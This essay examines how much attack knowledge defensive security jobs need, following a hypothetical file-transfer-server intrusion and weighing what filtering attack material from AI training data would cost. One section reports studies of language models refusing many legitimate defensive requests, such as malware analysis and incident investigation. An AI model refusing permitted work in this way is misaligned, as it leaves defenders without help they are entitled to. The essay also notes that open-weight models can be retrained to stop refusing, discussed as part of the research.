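# The attack knowledge that defensive security work requires, and what AI models would lose without it

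## Defensive security jobs and the kinds of attack knowledge they use

Defensive security is the work of protecting computer systems and their data from people who try to break in, spy, steal or sabotage. Defenders repair software, configure machines, monitor networks and investigate incidents. They spend much of their time studying attacks. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, lists some routine tasks: analysing malicious software, studying attack code to judge how far the damage could spread, removing an intruder's footholds, scanning the defenders' own network for flaws, and taking attackers' tools apart to recognise their use later. Much of this work looks like attacking on the surface.

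AI language models now help with most of these tasks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on security and LLM agents, which are systems in which a language model plans, calls software tools, observes the results and adjusts. It found agents used for detection, forensics and repair, and also for attacks. A developer who wants to keep a model from helping attackers can remove attack material from its training data, meaning text, code and data that describe or contain attack code, malicious software or break-ins. Defenders may then lose some of the model's help too, and how much they lose depends on what their jobs require them to know about attacks. Following a single break-in from start to finish is a simple way to compare those jobs.

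### One intrusion, from first access to data theft

A hypothetical company distributes machine parts, and its suppliers upload invoices to a file-transfer server that faces the internet. When a file arrives, the server's program inserts the file's name into an operating system command without checking it for characters that have a special meaning in such commands. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone break a security rule. The glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability*. Several also cover procedures and internal controls, so a careless routine for resetting passwords would count too.

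A penetration tester, who attacks a system with its owner's permission and reports the weaknesses, could have found the mistake first. The company hired one in the spring, but the contract covered only the web shop. If it had covered the invoice server, the tester might have uploaded a file whose name made the server pause for ten seconds. The pause would have shown that the flaw was real without harming anything. Security people call this a proof of concept, or PoC.

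An intruder finds the flaw instead and uploads a file whose name contains a hidden command, which the server runs. The crafted name is an exploit, meaning input or code that uses a vulnerability to gain something. The payload is the part that does the intruder's work once the flaw lets it through, here an instruction to download a small program. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review by Google Cloud's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. They were the most common method for the sixth year in a row.

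The downloaded program is malware, software written to do harm or to serve an intruder. Every few minutes it contacts a domain that the intruder controls and fetches new commands. This channel is called command and control (C2). The intruder uses it to search the server, find a database password in a configuration file and log in to the customer records.

The system administrator installs updates, manages accounts and decides which machines can connect to each other. In this case, the administrator helped the intruder by leaving the password in the file and by letting the server open connections to any address on the internet. A stricter connection setting would have stopped the payload from fetching the malware. Removing the password and restricting connections don't require knowing how to build the exploit, but these precautions make more sense to someone who knows, in outline, that intruders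 look for stored passwords and that malware usually has to connect to an outside machine.

On the fourteenth day, the intruder packs the customer records into an archive and starts sending it out in pieces. This triggers an alert from a rule that a detection engineer wrote to flag unusually large transfers from the database to another server at night. Such rules are machine-readable patterns, and the US government glossary CISA's *Explore Terms* gives exploits and attackers' tools as examples of what they can identify. This engineer's rule describes behaviour instead, so a poorly configured backup would also have triggered it. The two-week delay is realistic, since the median time before detection in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations.

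An incident responder takes over and has to work out how the intruder got in, which machines are affected and what data has left the network. The responder finds the unfamiliar program and passes it to a malware analyst, who takes it apart to learn what it can do. The analyst reports the C2 domain and a file hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the program's contents. Both are indicators of compromise, concrete traces of an intrusion that defenders can search for elsewhere. (NIST's definition of *indicator* is a little wider and includes signs that an attack is imminent.) The responder searches the company's other machines for both and finds a second infected server that nobody had suspected.

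Last, the patch developer, who works for the maker of the file-transfer software, changes the program so that it never treats a file name as part of a command. The developer then checks that the ten-second pause no longer happens and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Customers often get such repairs too late. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch was available.

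Defenders have long described intrusions as a series of stages like this. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms maker Lockheed Martin set out the "intrusion kill chain" in their paper *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They objected that conventional tools focused on vulnerabilities and that incident response assumed that an intrusion had already succeeded. An article by a member of the same team, published by the training organisation SANS, divides an intrusion into seven phases, each with its own indicators, and gives a C2 domain as an example. The research organisation MITRE (2012) then matched defensive work to the stages, starting with searching open sources for warnings while an attacker is still scouting.

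Shahriar and colleagues list the stages of attack and the tasks of defence separately. The attack stages run from reconnaissance through exploitation to persistence (keeping a foothold) and exfiltration (taking the data out). The defensive tasks are detection, triage, remediation and response, along with threat hunting, forensics and root-cause analysis. The two lists do not match item for item. A penetration tester works through the attack stages in order, while an incident responder starts with what the attack left behind and reasons backwards, so the two jobs use what may be the same knowledge in different ways.

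### Four levels of attack detail

"Attack knowledge" ranges from a textbook paragraph about an attack to a program that breaks into a bank. The levels below are a working distinction, not an industry standard.

| Level | What material at this level contains | Example from the invoice server |
|---|---|---|
| General concepts | How a type of attack works and why it succeeds | An explanation that a program may run hidden commands if it passes unchecked text to the operating system |
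| Recognition of attack traces | What an attack leaves in files, logs and network traffic | The C2 domain, or a log entry in which the file-transfer program starts a command shell |
| Reproduction of a flaw | Input or steps that make one particular vulnerability show itself | The file name that makes the server pause |
| Working exploit or full intrusion | Code or steps that gain control, or that lead from entry to the attacker's goal | The file name that installs the malware, or the whole route from there to the customer records |

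*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates analysis, proof of concept (PoC) and exploit. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the analysis explains the faulty error handling, the PoC is an input that crashes PHP, and the exploit is code that gives remote control of the server.

Once someone can reproduce a flaw, the work left to exploit it varies a great deal. Someone who can make the invoice server pause can make it do something worse with a small change, but a crash like the one in PHP may leave an attacker with a lot of work to do. Real documents also mix levels of attack knowledge. A report on the parts company's intrusion might explain the type of flaw, list the domain and the hash, and quote the crafted file name from the server's log. A detection engineer can use that file name as a trace, but someone else could use it as an exploit against another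 company. A developer therefore cannot always remove the working exploits from a body of text and leave every trace in place.

### How a language model gets its knowledge

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and code through the model and adjusts the parameters to better predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model that predicts the rest of a vulnerability report well has learned something about vulnerabilities. Nobody enters these facts one by one or has a complete list of what the model has learned.

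Later training, often called post-training, uses a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of sample answers, ratings of answers, and exercises whose results a computer can check. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as bringing them out in a form that people can use. Post-training probably adds some capabilities too. A model that practises on thousands of hacking exercises may learn skills that no document taught it, so a developer who filters only the pretraining text could still let the model gain attack skills later.

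The model can also use information that it never learned if that information is in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This can be a log file, a page from a web search or the output of a tool. Such information does not change the model's parameters, and the model cannot use it in the next conversation unless someone supplies it again.

Data filtering removes documents from a model's training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could bear on biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list associated with the subject, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject that didn't list possible answers, while their scores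 on unrelated subjects held up. Another 10,000 steps of training, meant to put the knowledge back, restored little of it.

A filter can also remove single tokens and keep the rest of the document, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, their stand-in for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match their largest token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Token filtering matters for security because attack details often appear within ordinary manuals and bug reports. But neither team filtered any security material, and both worked with models far smaller than those defenders use now.

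### Missing knowledge, refusal and supplied facts

Suppose the malware analyst at the parts company asks a model what the unfamiliar program does and gets no useful answer. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse to answer, or a separate filter run by the provider may block the request. The remedy depends on the cause, because giving the analyst permission would resolve a refusal but wouldn't supply missing knowledge.

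Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company relaxes the safeguards on its Claude models for security professionals whose identity it has checked. One tier covers incident response, malware analysis and detection engineering, and a stricter one covers penetration testing and exploit development. Customers get the same models with fewer blocks, so the program is only useful if those models already have the skills.

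Refusals can be common even when every request is legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and none of those for log analysis. When the researchers took refused requests that mentioned the students' authorisation and deleted those mentions, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Rewording a request cannot add to what a model knows, so ignorance does not explain the refusals that disappeared. The overall rate is harder to interpret because it also counts vague, generic advice as refusal, and a model that lacked the knowledge would give such advice too.

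The problem persists in newer models. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models in 2026 and found that five of the seven closed ones refused every risky request and also between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, rarely refused. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues blame policies that ban broad topics and propose that developers weigh the technical content of each request, including its benefit to defenders. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) describes how a hosted model refused to help the AI company Hugging Face investigate a break-in it had suffered.

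Filtered models can also learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which suggests that a model may not have to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

Filtered models can still use the missing facts when someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put them to their models twice, once alone and once with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. The researchers suggest that a provider could therefore give trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge and deny it to everyone else. The same study also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, and it made models fail even with the passage supplied.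 A filtered model may therefore be much more useful than one with this kind of safeguard to a defender who already has the evidence.

The open-book result offers only limited reassurance, because the researchers designed the questions so that a layperson could answer them easily from the abstract. A malware analyst has no such explanation of an unfamiliar program and has to infer what it does, perhaps by drawing on experience with hundreds of earlier programs. A short document may be able to replace a missing fact, but it is much less certain that it can replace that sort of experience. Defensive jobs probably differ in how much of each they need.

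Each defensive use can be judged by what would happen to it if a developer removed exploit and intrusion material from a model's training data and changed nothing else. The use fails if the model can no longer do the job even with the evidence of the case in its prompt. It weakens if the model makes more mistakes, takes longer, or needs documents that an unfiltered model could do without. It survives if defenders would notice no real difference. The result will depend partly on how the developer filters the data. A filter that removed only working exploits might leave almost all the material a detection engineer reads, whereas one based on a list of forbidden words would probably also remove detection rules and incident reports, because they share much of their vocabulary with the attacks they describe.

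## The case that defence depends on attack knowledge

Many security professionals would expect such a filter to do serious harm, because they think people can defend a system well only if they know how real attacks work. In the United States this view has a slogan, "offense informs defense". Officials who held it drew up a ranked list of precautions that companies and public agencies still follow.

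### From the NSA to the CIS Controls

In the mid-2000s, Tony Sager led a group at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that looked for vulnerabilities in products and working systems. As Sager recalls in *What's in a Name?*, the group kept finding the same problems. Defenders already had more advice than they could use, and they most often asked him, "what do I do first?" A meeting to answer that question produced a two-page letter to friends in the government. It listed the most important first steps, based on the group's experience of testing systems and studying attackers.

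Sager's *A Community Attack Model* dates this NSA and Defense Department project to 2008. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expanded it and in February 2009 published a draft list of 20 "controls", or precautions, called the Consensus Audit Guidelines. SANS then took over the list, which became widely known as the SANS Top 20. It passed to a non-profit council in 2013 and to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), also a non-profit, in 2015. CIS merged the 20 controls into 18 in 2021, released version 8.1 in June 2024 and is working on a ninth version.

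Paller (2009), in *How the U.S. Changed Its Security Game*, explains why the government was ready for such a list. In March 2007, the head of a large defence contractor learned that the FBI had evidence that another country had stolen details of sensitive technology from the company. At a Pentagon meeting the following week, executives from other contractors reported similar breaches. Organisations had been paying consultants to write long compliance reports, which could satisfy a regulator without protecting the company's data.

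Paller wanted them to spend first on measures that demonstrably block known or expected attacks, or that limit the damage when an attack gets through. Under this approach, the experts who decided what good protection meant would be people who knew how attackers worked. Paller was an advocate as well as a witness, since he directed research at SANS, which promoted the list and sold security training. But the government held the same view. CSIS's *Twenty Important Controls for Effective Cyber Defense and FISMA Compliance* describes this view as a central tenet of the national cybersecurity initiative, and calls knowledge of successful attacks "the essential foundation on which to construct effective defenses".

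### How attacks set the ranking

The contributors included military agencies, the FBI, nuclear laboratories, penetration testers and incident handlers. They pooled what they had seen, following a rule printed in the SANS Institute's *Critical Controls for Effective Cyber Defense*: "Include only those controls that can be shown to stop known real-world attacks." The NSA then ranked the controls, favouring those that dealt with weaknesses attackers were already exploiting, worked against many kinds of attack, stopped attacks early or prevented serious damage. A 2012 SANS Institute poster gives the results.

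| NSA rating | What controls with this rating do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Remove conditions that all kinds of attackers exploit | Lists of devices and software, secure settings, finding and repairing vulnerabilities |
| High | Close known entry points for targeted attacks | Testing applications for flaws, controlling wireless devices |
| Medium | Leave less to attack, hinder an intruder's spread or limit damage | Log analysis, backups, incident response |
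| Low | Check, tune or manage other controls | Network design, penetration tests |

The first control on the SANS Institute's list is an inventory of every device on the network. The document includes it because attackers continuously scan organisations' networks, waiting for an unprotected machine to appear. In one common case, staff connect a new computer in the evening and leave its security updates until the next day. An attacker finds it overnight and installs a backdoor, a hidden way to return later. Intruders already inside the network also look for forgotten machines, such as test systems, and use them to reach other machines.

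The control removes what these attacks have in common, a machine that nobody is looking after. A tool scans the network for connected devices, and administrators compare the results with an approved list and isolate any that aren't on it. At the parts company, such a list might have drawn attention to the second infected server before the incident responder found it.

CIS now uses published data on attacks to rank precautions. It breaks five common types of attack, including ransomware and targeted intrusions, into techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. It then checks which precautions counter each technique. In the second version of this model, CIS found that its basic set of precautions countered 77% of the techniques in the five types and that the full set countered 91%. These are percentages of techniques, so the basic set wouldn't necessarily stop 77% of attacks,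 and CIS was scoring its own product. The most effective single precaution was a process for keeping settings secure, which shows that attack data can lead to very ordinary advice.

### Bejtlich's amendment

Richard Bejtlich, an intrusion detection specialist, thought the slogan described only half of the relationship. When the guidelines came out, he told readers in *Consensus Audit Guidelines Are Still Controls* (2009) to adopt the controls, but warned that this would "not tell you the score of the game". An organisation can have every precaution in place and still not know whether someone has broken in.

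Bejtlich returned to the subject that June in *Offense and Defense Inform Each Other*, a post on his TaoSecurity blog. By then people were using the slogan to mean that defenders should talk to their red team, a group that attacks its own organisation, with permission, to test its defences. Bejtlich called this a great idea but hardly a revolutionary one, and asked how a red team could simulate an adversary without knowing how that adversary operates. He distinguished a good red team, which breaks in with methods it happens to know, from a great one, which "can exploit a target using methods known to the adversary".

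The people who detect and investigate intrusions learn those methods first-hand, so red teams need to learn from them too. Suppose a red team breaks into the parts company by a route of its own. This shows that the company is vulnerable, but not whether its alerts would catch the criminals who usually rob parts distributors. To test that, the red team would have to copy those criminals' tools and habits, which it can learn from reports of earlier intrusions. If a developer removed such reports from a model's training data, the model would lose material it needs to imitate a particular attacker, even if the reports contained no working exploit.

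### The argument for teaching AI agents to hack

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to AI. They argue from economics and earlier research and report no new experiments.

Building a good exploit takes skilled people a long time, so attackers have either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used the same automated tools against thousands. After breaking in, they have tended to make money in standard ways such as ransomware, because searching each victim's files for something more valuable cost too much. An AI agent can study each target and adapt the attack to it at little extra cost.

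Such an agent can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose a successful attack earns $10,000, and tailoring it to one target costs $2,000 in human labour. The attacker breaks even if one attempt in five succeeds. If an agent cuts the cost to $2, one success in 5,000 is enough, and small organisations with obscure software become worth attacking.

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable tools. They answer that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first and still made money. Later evidence supports their view that criminals would adopt such tools. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* warned in September 2026 that adversaries increasingly use AI to automate intrusions.

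The next premise is that determined attackers will escape the restrictions AI developers impose. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a provider's screening and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Attackers may also know enough about AI to build their own offensive agents.

Data filtering needs a separate argument, because an attacker can't simply unlock knowledge that a model never had. Zhuo and colleagues argue that many attacks don't depend on memorised exploits, because a model can reason about how a system works, infer where it is weak and construct an attack. At the parts company, a model that understands ordinary programming could read the file-transfer program, notice the unchecked file name and work out what a malicious one would do.

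Filtering also does little to protect obscure software that never appeared in the training data, since there were no exploits for that software to remove. An agent can also look up missing information while it works. The filter has to catch everything that matters, while an attacker can profit from occasional success. Zhuo and colleagues did not train a filtered model to test these arguments, but the Chinese company Moonshot later removed attack material from a model's training and found that the model kept most of its hacking ability.

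The last premise is that defenders' current tools and staff are not enough. Tools that search code can find vulnerabilities but are poor at predicting how an attacker would use them. Penetration testers can work this out, but there are too few of them to examine every system that cheap AI attacks put at risk. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need offensive agents of their own, or they will "be forced to reverse-engineer them after attacks have already succeeded".

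They propose to train these agents in cyber ranges, isolated copies of real networks where a computer can check whether an attack worked. The operators would log everything an agent does, measure its abilities and decide on that basis where it may run. The offensive agents would stay inside the ranges, but their findings would become suggested patches and regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned. Developers could then use this material to build separate agents that only detect attacks, find their causes and make repairs. They could release these defensive agents to everyone.

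The plan has practical problems, some of which Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge. Good records of complex attacks are hard to get, labelling them takes experts, and keeping a capable attacking agent from people who would misuse it may be harder than building it. The argument may also weaken the case for the plan, because if offensive skill is so easy to acquire that developers can't keep it from criminals, defenders may be able to acquire it without much help from developers too.

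### Who needs the details

The history of the controls is good evidence that knowledge of attacks should decide what defenders do first. The firewall designer Marcus Ranum has questioned whether defenders should learn to hack at all. Even someone who accepts that knowledge of attacks should set priorities can doubt that every defender needs to know about exploits. The administrator who keeps the device inventory doesn't need to know which exploit an intruder would use, because the inventory helps against all of them.

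In one of Paller's own examples, NSA helped the US Air Force choose Windows settings that would make its computers harder to attack, and Microsoft sold it 500,000 copies with those settings already in place. The people using the computers got the protection without learning anything about attacks. CIS expects the same division of labour, and it built its scoring model because it knew many organisations couldn't do such an analysis themselves.

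NSA's low rating for penetration tests adds only weak support, because it gave that rating to controls that check or manage other controls, and a check can still uncover a disastrous mistake. Penetration testers also helped write the list.

NSA's 2026 guide starts with an inventory, patches and logins that require more than a password, and leaves the imitation of adversaries to the last stage. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA likewise considers many longstanding practices critical against attackers with powerful new tools. A company can follow NSA's advice with a model that knows nothing about exploits. But NSA also checked its recommendations against AI-generated attack plans, which required some source of realistic attacks.

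Zhuo and colleagues accept a version of this division when they propose separate defensive agents, but attack details would still get into the defensive material. For example, a regression test for the invoice server might have to upload a file with the name that makes the server pause, which would make the test a proof of concept. If a developer filtered out every proof of concept, the defensive agent would lose some of what it was supposed to learn from the offensive agent.

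### Predictions for a filtered model

The strongest version of this view is that a filtered model would be worse at nearly every defensive job. It would misjudge which weaknesses attackers are likely to use, overlook ways of combining small flaws into a serious attack, and imitate real criminals poorly for red teams. A more modest version is that filtering would mainly hurt specialists who study attacks and turn what they learn into rules, patches and advice. In that case, an administrator with a filtered model would notice little difference, as long as the specialists had a better one and kept publishing their results.

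The strong version of this case is hard to reconcile with the claim that filtering barely reduces a model's ability to attack. A model that can work out how an attacker would use a hostile file name to take over the invoice server has also found the flaw the patch developer needs to fix. If an attacker's agent can look up whatever the filter removed, so can a defender's. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use facts supplied in a prompt.

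Both claims can be true if they concern different tasks. An attacker can use any way in, so general reasoning may be enough to find one. An incident responder may need to know that a certain group registers a certain kind of domain or always steals passwords before it touches a database. Nobody can deduce those habits from the victim's code. So a filtered model might still be quite good at breaking into the parts company and repairing its server, but poor at recognising who had broken in or where to look for them next.

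## The case that most defence needs little attack detail

Many security engineers start by deciding what a system should do, rather than by studying how intruders might attack it. They build the system so that it can do little else, and expect this to stop most attacks, including some that nobody has invented yet. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) defines security as freedom from conditions that can cause unacceptable losses of assets. These conditions include human mistakes, faulty components and natural disasters as well as attacks. The parts company, for example, needs a backup of its customer records whether a criminal or a burst pipe destroys the originals.

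### Ranum's case against cataloguing attacks

Marcus Ranum put the view more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). One of the six is "enumerating badness", which means listing everything harmful and blocking it, as antivirus programs did. Ranum estimated that a typical antivirus program detected about 75,000 viruses, while he had installed only 30 or so legitimate applications. He thought it absurd to track 2,500 bad programs for every good one.

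The alternative is allow-listing, in which the owner approves the 30 applications and the operating system refuses to run anything else. A new virus fails on the day it appears because it isn't on the list, and the owner doesn't need to know it exists. An antivirus company, by contrast, has to obtain a sample of each new virus, analyse it and send out an update. Ranum quoted industry analysts who counted 200 to 700 new threats a month, so the company would have to do this 2,400 to 8,400 times a year.

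An allow-list also takes some upkeep. If each of the 30 applications is updated monthly and the list identifies programs by their hashes, the owner has to approve 360 new files a year. Measured in yearly work, the allow-list's advantage is between 7 and 23 to one, which is still large but far below 2,500 to one. An antivirus company can also do its work once for millions of customers, whereas every organisation has to draw up its own allow-list. When executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for this, he asked how they could call themselves technology officers without knowing what their technology was doing.

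The security writer Daniel Miessler liked the principle for new designs, but replied that administrators look after systems other people wrote and barely have the power to get patches installed, let alone rethink everything. His objection is a good one for an office where staff try out new software every week, but much weaker for the invoice server, which does one job and needs a handful of programs. The programmer Jeff Atwood, in a post also called *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, suggested the reasonable compromise that lists of bad things are fine for spot fixes but not as the main defence.

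The same approach works for the data a program receives. Ranum once persuaded a bank to let only correctly formed web addresses through to its site and to divert all other requests to a locked-down machine. The maker of the file-transfer software could have accepted only file names made up of letters, digits, hyphens and a full stop. The intruder's hidden command would have failed, and the programmer wouldn't have needed to know what such commands look like.

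Allow-listing is less effective against an intruder who misuses approved programs. On the invoice server, it would have blocked the downloaded malware but probably not the command shell, because administrators use the shell too. The intruder could still have used it to search for the database password. An administrator who knows in outline that intruders often use a machine's own tools can restrict those tools as well.

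Ranum also criticised "penetrate and patch", the cycle of attacking a product, fixing the flaw and attacking it again. If this worked, he argued, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of two or three a month. He contrasted it with Postfix and qmail, two mail programs that had had very few bugs and whose designers had split them into parts with limited permissions. He thought penetration testing improves a badly designed system by trial and error and finds nothing useful in a well-designed one.

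He also advised defenders against teaching themselves to hack, because each exploit becomes useless once everyone has patched the flaw. Five years earlier, in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), a column for the system administrators' magazine *;login:*, he had argued that defenders can nearly always test for a vulnerability without exploiting it. For example, a tool could report that a program needs an upgrade. He also doubted that published bug details taught programmers much, since most attacks relied on familiar kinds of mistakes. In 1988 the Morris worm exploited buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and programmers were still making that mistake in 2000.

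### Errata Security's reply

Errata Security, which carried out penetration tests, accuses Ranum of caricature in *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008). A good tester who guesses a password recommends a stricter password policy and regular checks, as well as changing the password. After breaking into a server through a memory error, the tester recommends protections for every server. An attack used this way can lead to the kind of redesign that Ranum wanted.

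The firm also rejected the Internet Explorer example, because programmers kept adding code that brought new flaws. The flaws could have run out only if everyone had stopped developing software and spent ten years repairing Windows 98. This objection is right, and it invalidates Ranum's proof that patching fails. But it also supports his larger case. If new code keeps bringing flaws, people who only search for them will never finish, so it makes sense to change how programmers write code. Errata Security partly conceded this when it said that security work should arguably concentrate on new products.

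Its best argument is that "Do it right the first time" is useless advice to designers who don't know what right looks like. The firm still met programmers who thought that nobody could exploit certain memory errors, and it convinced them by demonstrating an exploit. Ranum had dismissed a similar use of attack tools, to persuade reluctant customers, as a matter for management and interpersonal skills. Perhaps it is, but a demonstration is a good way to persuade someone. The programmers need only the general concept afterwards, but somebody had to build the exploit.

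Ranum's prediction that the admiration of hacking would die out within ten years was wrong. Companies still pay penetration testers, and Anthropic makes special arrangements for them. His claim that exploits go stale is true only where people install their patches, and recent breach data show that they often don't. Miessler also objected that anyone who learns hacking properly learns how memory and networks work, which is engineering. Ranum's point about design is stronger. The owners of a well-designed system don't need much attack knowledge, as long as someone else checks that the design works.

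### Everyday precautions and current breaches

Much of the work of protecting an ordinary company starts from knowing how its systems should behave. The tasks below need only general concepts, the lowest of the four levels of attack detail, and an administrator could keep an inventory without even those. Knowing more about attacks mostly helps people decide what to do first or notice what they have overlooked.

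| Task | What defenders work from | What attack knowledge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | A list of approved devices and software | Where intruders look for neglected machines |
| Default-deny access | The programs and connections that the business needs | Which approved programs intruders misuse |
| Multi-factor authentication | Who should be able to log in to what | Which kinds of second proof criminals can talk people out of |
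| Routine patching | Software makers' notices and a test machine | Which flaws attackers are using now |
| Secure configuration | The settings each program needs for its job | Which loose settings intruders use most |
| Backup | The data that the business can't afford to lose | That ransomware gangs also try to destroy backups |
| Memory-safe languages | The rules of the language | Which older components to replace first |
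| Formal verification | An exact statement of what the program must do | Attacks that the statement left out |

Most of these additions are also general concepts. The misuse of approved programs is the main exception, because spotting it may require knowledge of attack traces.

Companies often neglect these tasks. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in the telecoms company's latest yearly review began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability. For the first time in 19 years, this was more common than entry with stolen credentials such as passwords. Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, puts credential abuse at 13%.

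The rise of exploits does not necessarily mean that defenders need to study them more. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied had fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws in a catalogue kept by CISA, down from 38% a year earlier. The catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, so these organisations could already look up the most important fact about them. They seem to have lacked time, since the median organisation had 16 such flaws to repair, up from 11, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

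An administrator can act on that catalogue without knowing how any exploit works. Faster patching would not be enough by itself, because some attacks begin before a patch exists. Verizon also warns that AI has helped attackers cut the time to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. A server that accepts few connections and runs few programs has some protection until it is patched.

Intruders who exploit a flaw to get in often don't exploit another one afterwards. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage, and that 83% of cases of privilege escalation, in which intruders gain more rights than they started with, did not involve exploiting a vulnerability. The intruder at the parts company, for example, entered with an exploit and then used a password from a configuration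 file.

Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It would have protected the company's staff accounts but perhaps not the database account, because a program can't answer a prompt on a phone. A secure configuration would have kept the password out of the file and limited what the account could read. Criminals also call or text people to trick them, and according to Verizon, the success rate is 40% higher than for email phishing. An administrator who knows this might choose hardware keys, which give employees no code to read out to a caller.

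Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches, and 69% of victims reported not paying. A company with a recent backup can restore its files without buying a key from the criminals. A backup can't undo the theft of data, so it would not have helped the parts company much.

These figures are better evidence of neglect than of how well the precautions work. An attack that fails at the login page never becomes a breach, so nobody counts it. A Verizon executive calls the fundamentals the most effective defence. CIS, which contributes to the review, agrees, and it publishes the controls that the review recommends. Neither compares similar companies with and without the precautions.

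### Memory-safe languages and formal proofs

Google has better measurements for one precaution, the choice of programming language. In C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, which an attacker may be able to use to take control. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such errors, either by refusing to compile the code or by stopping the program when it tries to access memory outside the block it was given. Programmers can follow Rust's rules without knowing how an attacker would exploit a violation.

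Android's developers began to write more of their new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Google (2024) reports that memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink only because other flaws multiplied. Google was also making its older code safer during those years, so the switch to memory-safe languages may not explain the whole decline.

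Vander Stoep also compares the density of the flaws. Android's developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and they found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is very little to base a rate on, but if the same code contained five more, the rate would be 1.2 per million, and the C and C++ rate would still be some 800 times higher.

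It is unclear how thoroughly anyone had searched the newer code. Microsoft's FORGE Lab has since used an AI-powered scanner on Rust's standard library, on which most Rust programs rely. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several memory errors there, some of which a program can trigger even if its own code follows all the safety rules. The errors come from sections marked "unsafe", in which programmers take over some of the compiler's responsibility. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. The library's programmers had assumed that other code would not stop abruptly, that users' code was correct, or that the underlying system could be trusted.

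These discoveries support Errata Security's view that someone has to keep looking for flaws, even in carefully designed software, but they don't show that the search requires working exploits. A broken safety guarantee is reason enough to repair a library, whether or not an attacker could take advantage of it.

Android's experience with Rust also weakens the complaint that good design is impractical. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers undid medium-sized and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from largely the same group of developers, though the two languages may still have been used for different tasks. The comparison covers new code, so it applies less to Miessler's administrator, who has to keep using old code.

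Rust would not have protected the invoice server, because passing a file name to a command shell isn't a memory error. Android also still needs plenty of patches. Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that the worst of that month's flaws let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the phone's user. But attackers still favour memory errors, and at least three of the five most common weaknesses in CISA's catalogue are memory errors. A software maker can use such counts, which contain no exploits, to decide whether a new language is worth the trouble.

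Formal verification goes further than a safe language. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it will do so for every possible input. A computer usually checks the steps of the proof. For the invoice server, they might prove that no part of a file name can reach the operating system as a command. The proof would cover every hostile file name, including those no attacker has tried.

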